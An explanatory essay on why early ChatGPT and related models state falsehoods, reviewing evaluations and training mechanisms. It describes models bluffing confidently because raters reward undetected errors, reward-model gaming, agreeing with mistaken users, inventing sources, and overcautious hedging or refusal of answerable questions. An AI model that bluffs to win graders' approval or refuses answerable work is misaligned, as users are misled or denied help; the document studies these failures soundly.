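Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023), in *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, used a larger set of simpler questions, 1,000 algebra word problems from the DRAW-1K dataset. They ran the problems in early January and again in mid-February, both times telling ChatGPT to give only the final numbers. In a third run without that instruction, ChatGPT wrote out its steps.

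| Result | January, answer only | February, answer only | February, working shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values correct | 135 | 134 | 513 |
| Some values correct | 25 | 26 | 287 |
| No value correct | 831 | 830 | 186 |
| Claimed there was no solution | 9 | 10 | 14 |

Every problem had a solution, so Shakarian and colleagues counted the last two rows as failures. The failure rate was 84% in January and the same in February, after OpenAI had announced improvements to ChatGPT's mathematics. With 1,000 problems in each run, a change of more than about three percentage points would probably have shown up.

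However, the two answer-only runs used different instructions. In February the January instruction produced what the researchers called "more erratic behavior", so they replaced it with a longer one that gave examples of the format and repeated several times that they wanted only numbers. OpenAI had evidently changed something, but the new wording could have masked a gain or a loss. OpenAI also altered the free model again on 13 February, to serve more users. The researchers say only that they ran their test in the middle of the month, so it may have come before or after that change.

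A more basic limit is that ChatGPT was not tested in January with its working shown. If the update had made it better at multi-step calculations, a test in which it was not allowed to write out the steps could easily have missed the improvement. GHOSTS partly fills this gap, because Frieder and colleagues let ChatGPT answer in its own way both times and still found almost no change.

### One problem in full

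The researchers printed ChatGPT's reply of 24 January to a problem about two whole numbers. One is three times the other, and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. Call the larger number x and the smaller one y. The two conditions become two equations:

x = 3y

y + 20 = x + 6

Since x equals 3y, the second equation becomes y + 20 = 3y + 6. Subtracting y and 6 from both sides leaves 14 = 2y, so y is 7 and x is 21. The answer checks, because 7 + 20 and 21 + 6 both equal 27.

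ChatGPT set up the right equations and simplified them correctly. It should then have written 2y = 14, but it made an error at that step and finished with 42 and 14, the numbers you get if you drop the 2 and take y to be 14.

The wrong answer is persuasive because 42 is three times 14, so anyone who checks only the first condition will accept it. It fails the second condition, since 14 + 20 is 34 and 42 + 6 is 48. A reader who can see the steps can also find the line where the 2 was dropped, while one who receives only "42, 14" has to test the numbers or solve the problem again.

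### Why writing out the steps helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes. If it has to reply with only the answer, it must do all the algebra internally before it writes the first digit. If it writes out the steps, it can use each line to work out the next. Getting from 14 = 2y to y = 7 is then a small task of a kind that appears many times in its training data.

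But a mistake also becomes part of the text. Frieder and colleagues noticed that when ChatGPT made an algebra mistake, it usually carried the error through the rest of the calculation. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish five steps without an error about 77% of the time and ten steps about 60% of the time. Shakarian and colleagues likewise found that ChatGPT failed more often on problems that needed more additions and subtractions, and the relationship was close to linear in all three runs.

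The fall from 830 wholly wrong answers to 186 may slightly overstate the benefit of having ChatGPT show its working. The researchers used the paid service, ChatGPT Plus, for the run with working, believing that it offered better access to the same model. But according to OpenAI's release notes, a faster version, formerly called Turbo, became the default for Plus subscribers on 13 February. The two February runs may have used different models, though the switch to a faster one is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

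Asking for steps also helps less when the hard part is finding an idea. Frieder and colleagues reworded 24 olympiad questions, either asking ChatGPT to go step by step or stating the task more explicitly. ChatGPT then made fewer false statements and miscalculations but more errors of logic, and its average rating rose only slightly. It usually showed some of its working without being asked, so the request added little.

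### Was ChatGPT more factual?

Neither group tested ChatGPT on ordinary facts, an area OpenAI said it had improved in both January updates. There seems to be no controlled comparison of the versions on general knowledge, only some weaker evidence.

A writer for Search Engine Journal tried the new version as soon as it came out and collected other people's attempts from Twitter. Earlier versions had abandoned a correct answer if the user said that their wife disagreed, but the new one kept its answer in the writer's test. It still gave the wrong answer when asked whether Shaquille O'Neal or Yao Ming, both basketball players, was taller, though it stated both heights correctly. It also got math word problems wrong, answering 46% instead of 44%. Another user gave it the calculator section of a 2020 SAT, the American college admission test, and counted two mistakes. The writer suspected that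 the model had been exposed to similar test questions before.

In *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions* (2023), Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported what looked like a much larger gain. They had 33 doctors write questions in their own specialties and rate ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 6. Of 180 answers, 36 scored 2 or lower. When the researchers asked 34 of those questions again 8 to 17 days later, 26 answers improved, 7 stayed the same and 1 got worse. Their median rating rose from 2 to 4. The researchers suggested that continuous updates and user feedback might explain the improvement.

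The design makes it doubtful that OpenAI's updates explain the improvement, because Goodman and colleagues asked again only the questions that ChatGPT had answered badly. Suppose an unchanging model has a 20% chance of answering any given question badly. It will get about 20 of 100 questions wrong, and about 16 of those 20 right when asked again, so it will appear to improve only because of how the questions were selected. The answer in the example they print also improved without an announced update. Asked how long a certain stroke patient should take two clot-preventing drugs together, ChatGPT said at least a year on 9 January, which earned a 1, and at least 90 days on 20 January, which earned a 6.

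Researchers made a fairer comparison by repeating all 125 multiple-choice practice questions for the ophthalmology board examination. The 9 January version answered 58 correctly (46%), and the 13 February version answered 73 (58%). A gap that size would arise by chance a little more than 5% of the time if the two runs were independent. As in GHOSTS, the gains were uneven. The score on general medicine fell from 11 out of 14 to 9, while all three questions on the retina went from wrong to right. Some questions required calculation or diagnosis, so the higher score could reflect better reasoning as well as better recall.

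That is the best evidence that OpenAI's claim about factuality was true, but it is modest, and it combines the effects of the 30 January and 13 February changes. Nobody can now repeat the experiment properly, because the 9 January version was public for only three weeks and OpenAI retired the older GPT-3.5 model it had kept available to subscribers in May 2023.

Later versions did not improve steadily either. *Global-Liar* (2024) compared how well the March and June 2023 editions of GPT-4 judged whether statements were true. The March edition did better, partly because the June edition was more cautious and more often called true statements "unclear". The change OpenAI made in December 2022 was in the opposite direction.

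### GPT-4, browsing and code

The next clear gain came from GPT-4, which OpenAI released to paying subscribers in March 2023. Frieder and colleagues tested it on 170 of their questions, chosen so that the average and spread of ChatGPT's ratings matched those on the full set. GPT-4's ratings averaged 4.15. The share of perfect answers almost doubled, and the share rated 1 or 2 roughly halved. GPT-4 still failed the olympiad problems and one chapter of graduate exercises, and made mistakes in simple calculations.

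OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points above the latest GPT-3.5 model on its in-house factual tests. On a public set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 92.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 57.1%. That gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because OpenAI's table lists worked steps in the prompt for GPT-4 but not for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had included some of the set's practice problems in GPT-4's training. Goodman and colleagues also found an improvement, using a sounder method. They put all 44 of their questions on melanoma and immunotherapy to GPT-4, whatever their first score, and the average rating rose from 5.2 to 5.7 out of 6. GPT-4's lower rate of invented references is consistent with these improvements.

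In the same months OpenAI began connecting the model to tools, which deal with some errors in a different way. Code Interpreter, which opened to people on a waiting list from 23 March and to all paying subscribers in July, let the model write and run a short Python program. A program given the two equations from the word problem will return 21 and 7 every time, which prevents the slip that produced 42 and 14. But the model still has to write the right equations. In the riddle about the sister who is three years younger than a 70-year-old, if the model writes a program that adds 3 to 70, it will still get the wrong answer, 73.

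With browsing, a model may find information it lacks, such as the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. OpenAI opened the feature to all paying subscribers as a test in May 2023, switched it off on 3 July because it sometimes reproduced the full text of web pages, and brought it back in late September. During 2023 both tools were for paying customers only, so people using the free version continued to get answers from the model's memory. Even with search available, a model can fail to use it or copy what it finds incorrectly, and later audits of references found both failures.

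## Why the training favoured an answer over "I don't know"

The updates of early 2023 made ChatGPT modestly more accurate, but it still almost never expressed doubt. OpenAI had already given three reasons why this was hard to fix, all in one sentence of its launch post. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. The human-written examples it learned to imitate also misled it, because they reflected what their writers knew and the ideal answer depends on what the model knows. OpenAI did not elaborate, but simple numerical examples can show how each mechanism works.

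### No source of truth

When a program learns chess by reinforcement, the rules determine who won, but ChatGPT's training had no comparable way to determine whether an answer was true. A reward model scored the answers, and it had learned only which answers trainers tended to prefer. A false answer that a trainer mistook for a true one therefore counted as good.

As an illustration, suppose raters give 1 point to any answer they don't catch as wrong, 0 to an answer they do catch, and 0.5 to "I don't know". The model has a 20% chance of being right, and the raters catch 30% of wrong answers. A guess earns the point when it is right, and also when it is wrong and nobody notices:

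0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76

Since "I don't know" earns only 0.5, training would push the model to guess, even though four in five of its guesses are false.

If raters catch fewer than half of errors, guessing scores higher than the 0.5 given for "I don't know", even for a model that is never right. For the model that is right 20% of the time, raters would have to catch more than 62.5% of errors before "I don't know" scored higher. The programmers who judged ChatGPT's answers for Kabir and colleagues could search the web and run the code, and they caught about 61% of the wrong answers.

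A preference for long answers makes this worse. Suppose the raters catch 70% of errors, so that a guess scores 0.44 and declining is the better policy. If they also add 0.1 for any answer that looks thorough, the guess scores 0.54 and guessing is the better policy again. In the launch post, OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's wordiness to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. The same preference would count against a reply as short as "I don't know".

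OpenAI's trainers ranked answers instead of awarding points. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, discussed a drawback of this method in a 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley, whose announcement said he led a team working on ChatGPT and RLHF. According to The Decoder, he explained that the reward model learns from a ranking which of two answers is better, but little about how much better. A trainer who puts the right dissertation title first, "I don't know" second and a wrong title third will produce the same ranking whether the wrong title would be a nuisance or a disaster, although the decision to guess or decline should depend on that difference.

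Schulman also said that trainers sometimes lacked the information to check a statement. Long answers are even harder to judge because they are rarely wrong throughout; 100 lines of code might contain a single error. RLHF therefore relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right". In *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. ChatGPT's training used human preferences as a proxy for truth, and a reward model's predictions as a proxy for those preferences.

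### The price of caution

OpenAI could have told its trainers to rank "I don't know" above any answer they couldn't confirm. The model would have fabricated less but also held back correct answers. The table illustrates this with 100 questions in five groups of 20. The model has a 90% chance of being right on each question in the easiest group, and 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% in the others. It answers only when its chance of being right reaches a threshold.

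| Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined, but would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 42 | 18 | 40 | 8 |
| 60% | 32 | 8 | 60 | 18 |
| 80% | 18 | 2 | 80 | 32 |

Introducing a 40% threshold removes eight right answers and 32 wrong ones, a trade that most users would accept. Raising it from 60% to 80% removes 14 more right answers but only six more wrong ones, which makes sense only if an error does much more harm than a refusal. If the refusals that OpenAI reduced in December 2022 included admissions of ignorance, that update moved ChatGPT toward the top row.

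The model in the table can estimate its chance of being right on each question. A model that could not tell its easy questions from its hard ones would have to decline at random, and declining 40 of the 100 questions would then lose it 20 right answers instead of eight. Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a model can be taught never to answer questions about people, but that this is a weak substitute for declining when it lacks the answer.

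*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a small, 50-question test of this trade-off. When instructed to abstain where they should, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered no questions they should have declined, but each also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. GPT-3.5-turbo, a closer relative of the model behind early ChatGPT, still answered when it should have declined on 6% of the questions.

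*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) counts a low answer rate as a failing only when considered alongside the error rate. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini correctly answered 24% of the questions it attempted, while the company's gpt-5-thinking-mini correctly answered 46%.

### Imitating someone who knows something else

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to write what a person would have written, a kind of imitation also called behavior cloning. Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post from the time of GPT-3, explains what goes wrong when the model and the person know different things.

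Suppose a trainer looks up the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and writes it in a confident sentence, while the model's weights give five possible titles a 10% chance each and spread the rest over hundreds of others. To imitate the trainer well, the model must write a title, because the trainer would never write "I don't know". So it picks one and states it just as confidently, with no warning that it is a guess. In Gao's terms, the model guesses the information it is missing and then acts as though it had observed it.

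Schulman used a similar example in his Berkeley lecture. If the training examples include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the model learned the answer in pretraining, fine-tuning only teaches it to give answers it has already learned. But if they include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the title *Solo* was not in the pretraining text, the model learns to produce a name it has no basis for.

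The opposite error occurs when a trainer writes "I don't know" in reply to a question the model could have answered, which teaches the model to withhold the answer. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it can make people underestimate a model. Both errors can occur in one model, because a trainer may know more than it does about medieval history and less about chemistry. The same applies to skills. A model that imitates a person will use a calculator too rarely if that person is better at mental arithmetic than it is, and too often if the person is worse.

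Better training examples would solve the problem if trainers knew what the model knew, but they mostly don't. The same problem arises when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, as several groups did in 2023. Schulman predicted that such models would fabricate more, since they know less than ChatGPT. Goldberg added that they might also learn from ChatGPT's refusals to decline questions they could answer.

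Gao, Schulman and Goldberg all thought reinforcement learning could correct these errors. It scores answers the model writes itself, so bluffs will score badly if the scoring is accurate. Schulman proposed using written examples to show the model how to express uncertainty, question a premise or admit a mistake, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so.

The written examples are necessary because reinforcement can only strengthen replies that the model already sometimes produces. If a model says "I don't know" once in 10,000 replies, one pass through the 31,000 prompts OpenAI used for InstructGPT would yield about three chances to reward it. Goldberg suggested giving very high scores to correct answers, fairly low ones to abstentions and strongly negative ones to errors, but warned that this is hard to get right. It also requires a way to recognize errors, and the training had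 no source of truth for doing so.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. Several pointed out that if fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, the model may learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining. Goldberg had partly anticipated this, arguing that memorizing one answer does no harm. But developers want the model to generalize from its examples, and the general lesson it draws may be to make something up. Another reader noted that OpenAI's own measurements of InstructGPT seemed to contradict the theory, because the model fabricated less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. The argument about imitation identifies a pressure toward bluffing, but not how strong that pressure was in ChatGPT.

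### Errors from error-free text

Imitation and reward can explain why a model answers when it is unsure. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues also proved that pretraining produces wrong answers even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting its training text, but neither would achieve the aim of pretraining, which is to match the whole distribution of text, including sentences the model has not seen.

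The proof connects writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training text and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can take it. We count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when it writes is then at least about twice its error rate on this test:

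writing error ≥ 2 × test error − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output falls above the cutoff and how often the training text does.

A single birthday illustrates the formula. Suppose a model has no information about when someone was born and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff, so the model classifies them all as invalid. This is correct for the wrong dates but not for the true one, which makes up half the test, so the model's test error is 50%. No date lies above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks dates evenly will be wrong 364 times out of 365, also about 99.7%.

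A model could escape the bound by having a large δ, but pretraining works against that. If raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cutoff would improve the model's predictions, training will tend to make that change, which reduces δ. So a base model that never made an error would have to be badly calibrated.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues give a more specific floor. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This follows from an estimation method due to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. The supplement to the later *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls this chance the "missing mass". Suppose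 the text contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of further birthday questions would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never read, and it can only guess at those.

The model may have memorized the one-off birthdays, so it need not get those wrong. They are used to estimate how much is missing from the training data. The theorem also subtracts allowances for chance, about 12 percentage points for a million statements and one point for a billion, so the 20% floor is nearly exact only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the one-off share, so the floor cannot be much higher.

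This problem does not affect spelling and grammar, because their patterns recur throughout the text. Kalai and colleagues note that an algorithm can learn to label photographs of pets "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm, however advanced, could reliably label them with the pets' birthdays. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between one-off details and recurring regularities. The distinction fits the audits of references, in which models cited famous papers correctly and invented obscure ones.

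Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK has a different cause. Models receive text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer.

### Right-or-wrong grading

A base model's errors need not survive later training. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else would never fabricate. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate fabrication, and they blame its persistence on the way developers grade models.

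Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that responds "I don't know" has none. Under this grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Of two otherwise identical models, the one that always guesses will rank higher. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale might score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

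They propose telling the model, as part of each question, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when the model's confidence p exceeds the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. Some school examinations have long used penalties of this kind, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

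On SimpleQA, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but deducting even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini slightly ahead. Deducting a full point would give scores per 100 questions of −51 for o4-mini and −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, which is more than the difference in accuracy between the two models.

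Earlier researchers had also penalized wrong answers, but mostly without telling the model how large the penalty was. The model then has to guess how cautious to be, and no single model can be best on every test because different penalties call for different levels of caution. If each test stated its confidence threshold for answering, one model could do best on all of them by adjusting when it answers. Kalai and colleagues want to add these thresholds to the popular tests because they expect a few specialist tests of fabrication to have little effect while hundreds of others reward guessing.

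### Whether grading is the main cause

The link between test scores and fabrication is indirect. OpenAI's summary of the paper says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but encourage developers to build models that guess. The link is even weaker for the ChatGPT of 2022, whose launch post describes written examples and rankings by trainers but does not mention test scores. Scores may have influenced which versions OpenAI kept, but the trainers' failure to catch errors directly affected the model's training.

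The later SimpleQA results also suggest that developers can resist the pressure to guess. OpenAI cut wrong answers by about two-thirds between the two models and lost very little accuracy, while the popular tests still graded answers only as right or wrong. Changing the tests would remove the penalty for not guessing, but a developer that cared enough about fabrication could act before they change.

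Other researchers list grading as one of several causes. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, name four: limits on what any program can compute or learn, flaws in the training data, tests that reward guessing, and settings that make text more varied but less accurate. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, add RLHF, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on their judgments may agree with a mistaken user, as ChatGPT sometimes did in early 2023.

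Mohsin and colleagues go further than Kalai and colleagues and call fabrication mathematically inevitable. In one of their proofs, they pair every possible model with its own question and define the true answer as something other than the model's reply, so every model is wrong at least once. The proof is valid, but a reply of "I don't know" would also count as wrong. It therefore shows only that no model can answer every question correctly. Kalai and colleagues accept this and deny only that a model must state a falsehood when it lacks the answer.

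### How often a model should decline, and whether it can tell

A chatbot that declined as often as the one in the table's bottom row would frustrate most people, even though 90% of its answers were right. How much caution is best depends on the use. Someone asking for a drug dose needs a high threshold, but a guess may be better than no answer for a programmer who can run the code in a few seconds or a reader who can confirm a book title with a quick search. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it does, and that this harm varies too much between users to build into a general test. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds, as long as the question states them.

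A model can also be honest about uncertainty without declining to answer. It can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant, or give a vaguer answer, such as a season instead of a date. Kalai and colleagues note that their scoring does not reward these distinctions, since it has only three categories: right, wrong and "I don't know". It would also be awkward for a chatbot to state a numerical confidence each time, such as 1/365 for a birthday.

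All of these remedies require a model to have some idea of whether it is right. A model that estimated a 90% chance of being right, but was right only 60% of the time, would answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. The evidence is fairly encouraging for simple questions. Müller and colleagues cite research in which larger models gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, and Schulman also thought that models could usually estimate whether they knew a short answer. Long answers are harder, because a model may be sure of most of a paragraph but unsure of one date in it.

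Even when a model's uncertainty is detectable, it may not affect the reply. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, which showed that it had no firm answer, but it did not decline to answer any of the three times.

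## What experiments found about post-training and admitting ignorance

If the arguments about rewards and imitation are correct, post-training makes a model guess when it should decline to answer. The cleanest test would be to ask the ChatGPT of November 2022 and its base model the same questions. Researchers have mostly run that comparison on related models, and the results are more mixed than the arguments suggest.

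### InstructGPT, stage by stage

InstructGPT is the closest relative of ChatGPT whose training was described in a published paper. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking answers for training, but reversed the order for the final evaluations because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They were looking for ways to put truthfulness first in training too, mainly by teaching the model to refuse, but worried that it would then refuse innocuous requests. The reward model therefore learned from rankings in which a more helpful answer could rank above a more accurate one.

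Even so, InstructGPT scored as more truthful than GPT-3. OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives scores for GPT-3, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and InstructGPT, which also went through RLHF. The scores combine models of several sizes.

| | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented information in closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
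| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing, the input contains all the information needed for the answer. On these tasks, the model trained only to imitate written examples made up information least often, and InstructGPT did so more than twice as often. The paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21%, which would make the gap wider.

One of Goldberg's readers cited these measurements against the theory that imitation teaches bluffing, but they fit it better than they seem to. The theory concerns questions where the trainer knows something the model doesn't, whereas in a closed-domain task both can see the same text. TruthfulQA is closer to the theory's case because the model must answer from memory. On that test, supervised fine-tuning brought no gain and RLHF nearly doubled the score, which is roughly what Gao, Schulman and Goldberg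 would expect.

The table's middle column shows a different supervised model from the one that became InstructGPT. According to the paper's appendix, the supervised model that OpenAI evaluated made 16 passes through its examples, while the one that went on to reinforcement learning made only two, with some pretraining text mixed in. This may account for some of the difference between 7.8% and 17.2%. Answer length could also matter. The demonstrations that contractors wrote for their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens (the fragments in which a model reads and writes text), and a model that imitates short answers has fewer chances to make something up.

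OpenAI also instructed its labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that acknowledge the limits of what anyone can know. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this instruction had made InstructGPT hedge too much. A pumpkin hit directly by a cannonball at high speed would very likely explode, but when they asked InstructGPT what would happen, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the weight of the ball and the material of the pumpkin among the unknowns.

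Hedging of this kind doesn't prevent fabrication. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT answered that there was no clear answer and that no hard scientific evidence supported any of the theories. But it also cited nonexistent experts who supposedly believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state.

After RLHF, InstructGPT could still abstain when told to. In one run of TruthfulQA, the prompt told the model to answer "I have no comment" when it was not certain. The RLHF models then tended to give a truthful but uninformative answer instead of a confident falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this. Without that instruction, the model's default behavior depended on the rankings used in training, which rarely dealt with questions the model was unsure about. Only 12% of the prompts used for the reward model were open questions of fact or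 opinion, compared with 46% that asked the model to write something.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it with the same method, but used a newer model and added conversations to the data. InstructGPT hedged on a question about a pumpkin, whereas ChatGPT almost never voiced doubt in mathematics. OpenAI may have corrected the excessive hedging between the two models.

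### What base models did instead of answering

The most cited evidence that post-training led models to give wrong answers where they had previously avoided answering comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested ten OpenAI models, from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to the GPT-4 of June 2023, and 22 open models from the LLaMA and BLOOM families. The questions covered sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. Each was asked in 15 wordings, producing about 4.2 million answers, which a program sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant.

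Across the GPT series, the share of correct answers rose and the share of avoidant ones fell sharply. From the smallest GPT-3 to text-davinci-003, a 2022 model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, wrong answers increasingly replaced avoidance. Avoidance rose slightly in the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared in GPT-4. The models were not much more likely to avoid hard questions than easy ones, so the extra failures on hard questions were mostly wrong answers.

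Zhou and colleagues summarize the change with the share of wrong answers among all responses that are either wrong or avoid the question. Suppose a base model gets 20 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 60. After post-training it gets 45 right, gets 45 wrong and avoids 10. Their measure rises from 20/80, or 25%, to 45/55, or 82%. The measure tracks how readily a model answers when it would be wrong, so it can rise sharply while the reliability of attempted answers stays the same, as it does here at 50%.

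In this study, "avoidance" includes text that isn't an answer at all, as well as explanations of why the model won't answer. Zhou and colleagues found that the base models' avoidance was mostly of the first kind. In an example from OpenAI's 2022 post, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a list of similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the big bang to a six-year-old. A grader would have to call that avoidance, even though GPT-3 didn't admit ignorance.

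After post-training, statements of ignorance made up a larger share of the remaining avoidant responses, though not consistently across models. So post-training removed failures that anyone could see in the base models, rather than silence. When a model answers a sum with more sums, the user knows that it has not helped, but when it gives a wrong total in a neat sentence, the user has to check the total to find the error.

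In a second experiment, participants judged whether the models' outputs were correct and often accepted wrong ones, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes seconds. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might have caught more errors.

OpenAI's models grew in size and changed in training at the same time, so comparing them can't show whether post-training caused the shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly. Three open LLaMA models and six open BLOOM models have versions with and without post-training that share the same pretraining. The post-trained versions avoided questions much less often and gave many more wrong answers. Wrong answers were also more common among the larger base models, so size contributed too. The post-trained BLOOM models had a form of supervised fine-tuning that used no human rankings, so the shift doesn't require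 RLHF.

This study is closer to ChatGPT than any other except InstructGPT's, because it tested text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, which are closely related to ChatGPT. But the tests ran through OpenAI's developer interface with randomness turned off, and the questions resemble puzzles more than requests for a biography or a reading list.

### From repetition to invention

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) examined what open models do when they run out of facts. One prompt began a numbered list by stating that the following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings, which have only five. After listing those five, a model has to repeat itself, invent colors, or find some way to stop.

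Larger models, and models with more pretraining, repeated themselves less and invented more, whether or not the prompt specified a number. In the Pythia family, as model size increased, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7 while the number of invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. No Pythia model declined when asked for 25 comics by a made-up artist. Invented titles accounted for about 15% of the items from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from the larger ones.

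Within a single reply, too, a model typically listed true items first, then false ones, then began to repeat itself. Correct answers early in a reply are therefore poor evidence that the later ones are correct, which matters for the audits that asked for 20 or 30 references at a time.

Instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, changed models' behavior in the same direction as increasing their size. The tuned models repeated less and invented more than their base versions, and in the OLMo and Llama families the invented share was often close to double. The chat version of Llama 3 70B was an exception because it stopped early or changed the subject. It listed fewer items of every kind, but the share of invented items among those it gave was about the same as before tuning.

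When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, nearly all of them fabricated more than without the instruction. InstructGPT, by contrast, fabricated less when OpenAI told it to answer "I have no comment" if uncertain. The difference might be that InstructGPT had a single question and a set phrase to use, while the other models had to recognize, partway through a fluent list, that they had run out of facts they could recall.

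Language models usually choose each word with some randomness, which keeps text from becoming repetitive. Increasing this randomness in Pythia-12B reduced repetition, but it also produced more invented items and fewer true ones. ChatGPT's answers varied from one attempt to the next, so randomness presumably made them less accurate too, though nobody has measured how much.

The list prompts are a rather contrived way to force an error, and Ivgi and colleagues point out that a commercial chatbot may add checks that a bare model lacks, so their results apply to ChatGPT only by analogy. Along with the findings on the GPT series, the results give a second reason to doubt that base models used to admit ignorance, because these models repeated themselves when they lacked a fact.

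### Calibration before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on multiple-choice exam questions, using the probability the model gave each option as its confidence. The base model was well calibrated, but after post-training its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. Ivgi and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training can leave a model stating falsehoods with high internal probability.

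Rewarding a model for correct answers could cause this. Suppose a base model correctly gives option A a 60% chance of being right and option B 40%. If training gives a reward of 1 for the right option and 0 for the wrong one, always choosing A earns 0.6 on average, whereas choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training therefore pushes the probability of A toward 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. Its accuracy rises slightly, but its probabilities no longer show its uncertainty. OpenAI didn't establish that this was the cause in GPT-4.

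The result covers only GPT-4 and one kind of question, and the first ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI used RLHF on both models, though. If GPT-3.5 lost calibration in the same way, even someone who could see its internal probabilities would have had trouble telling its guesses from its knowledge.

Supervised fine-tuning carries a different risk. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on short factual questions and varied the proportion that it could not already answer correctly. The model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it eventually learned them, its error rate on other questions rose in proportion.

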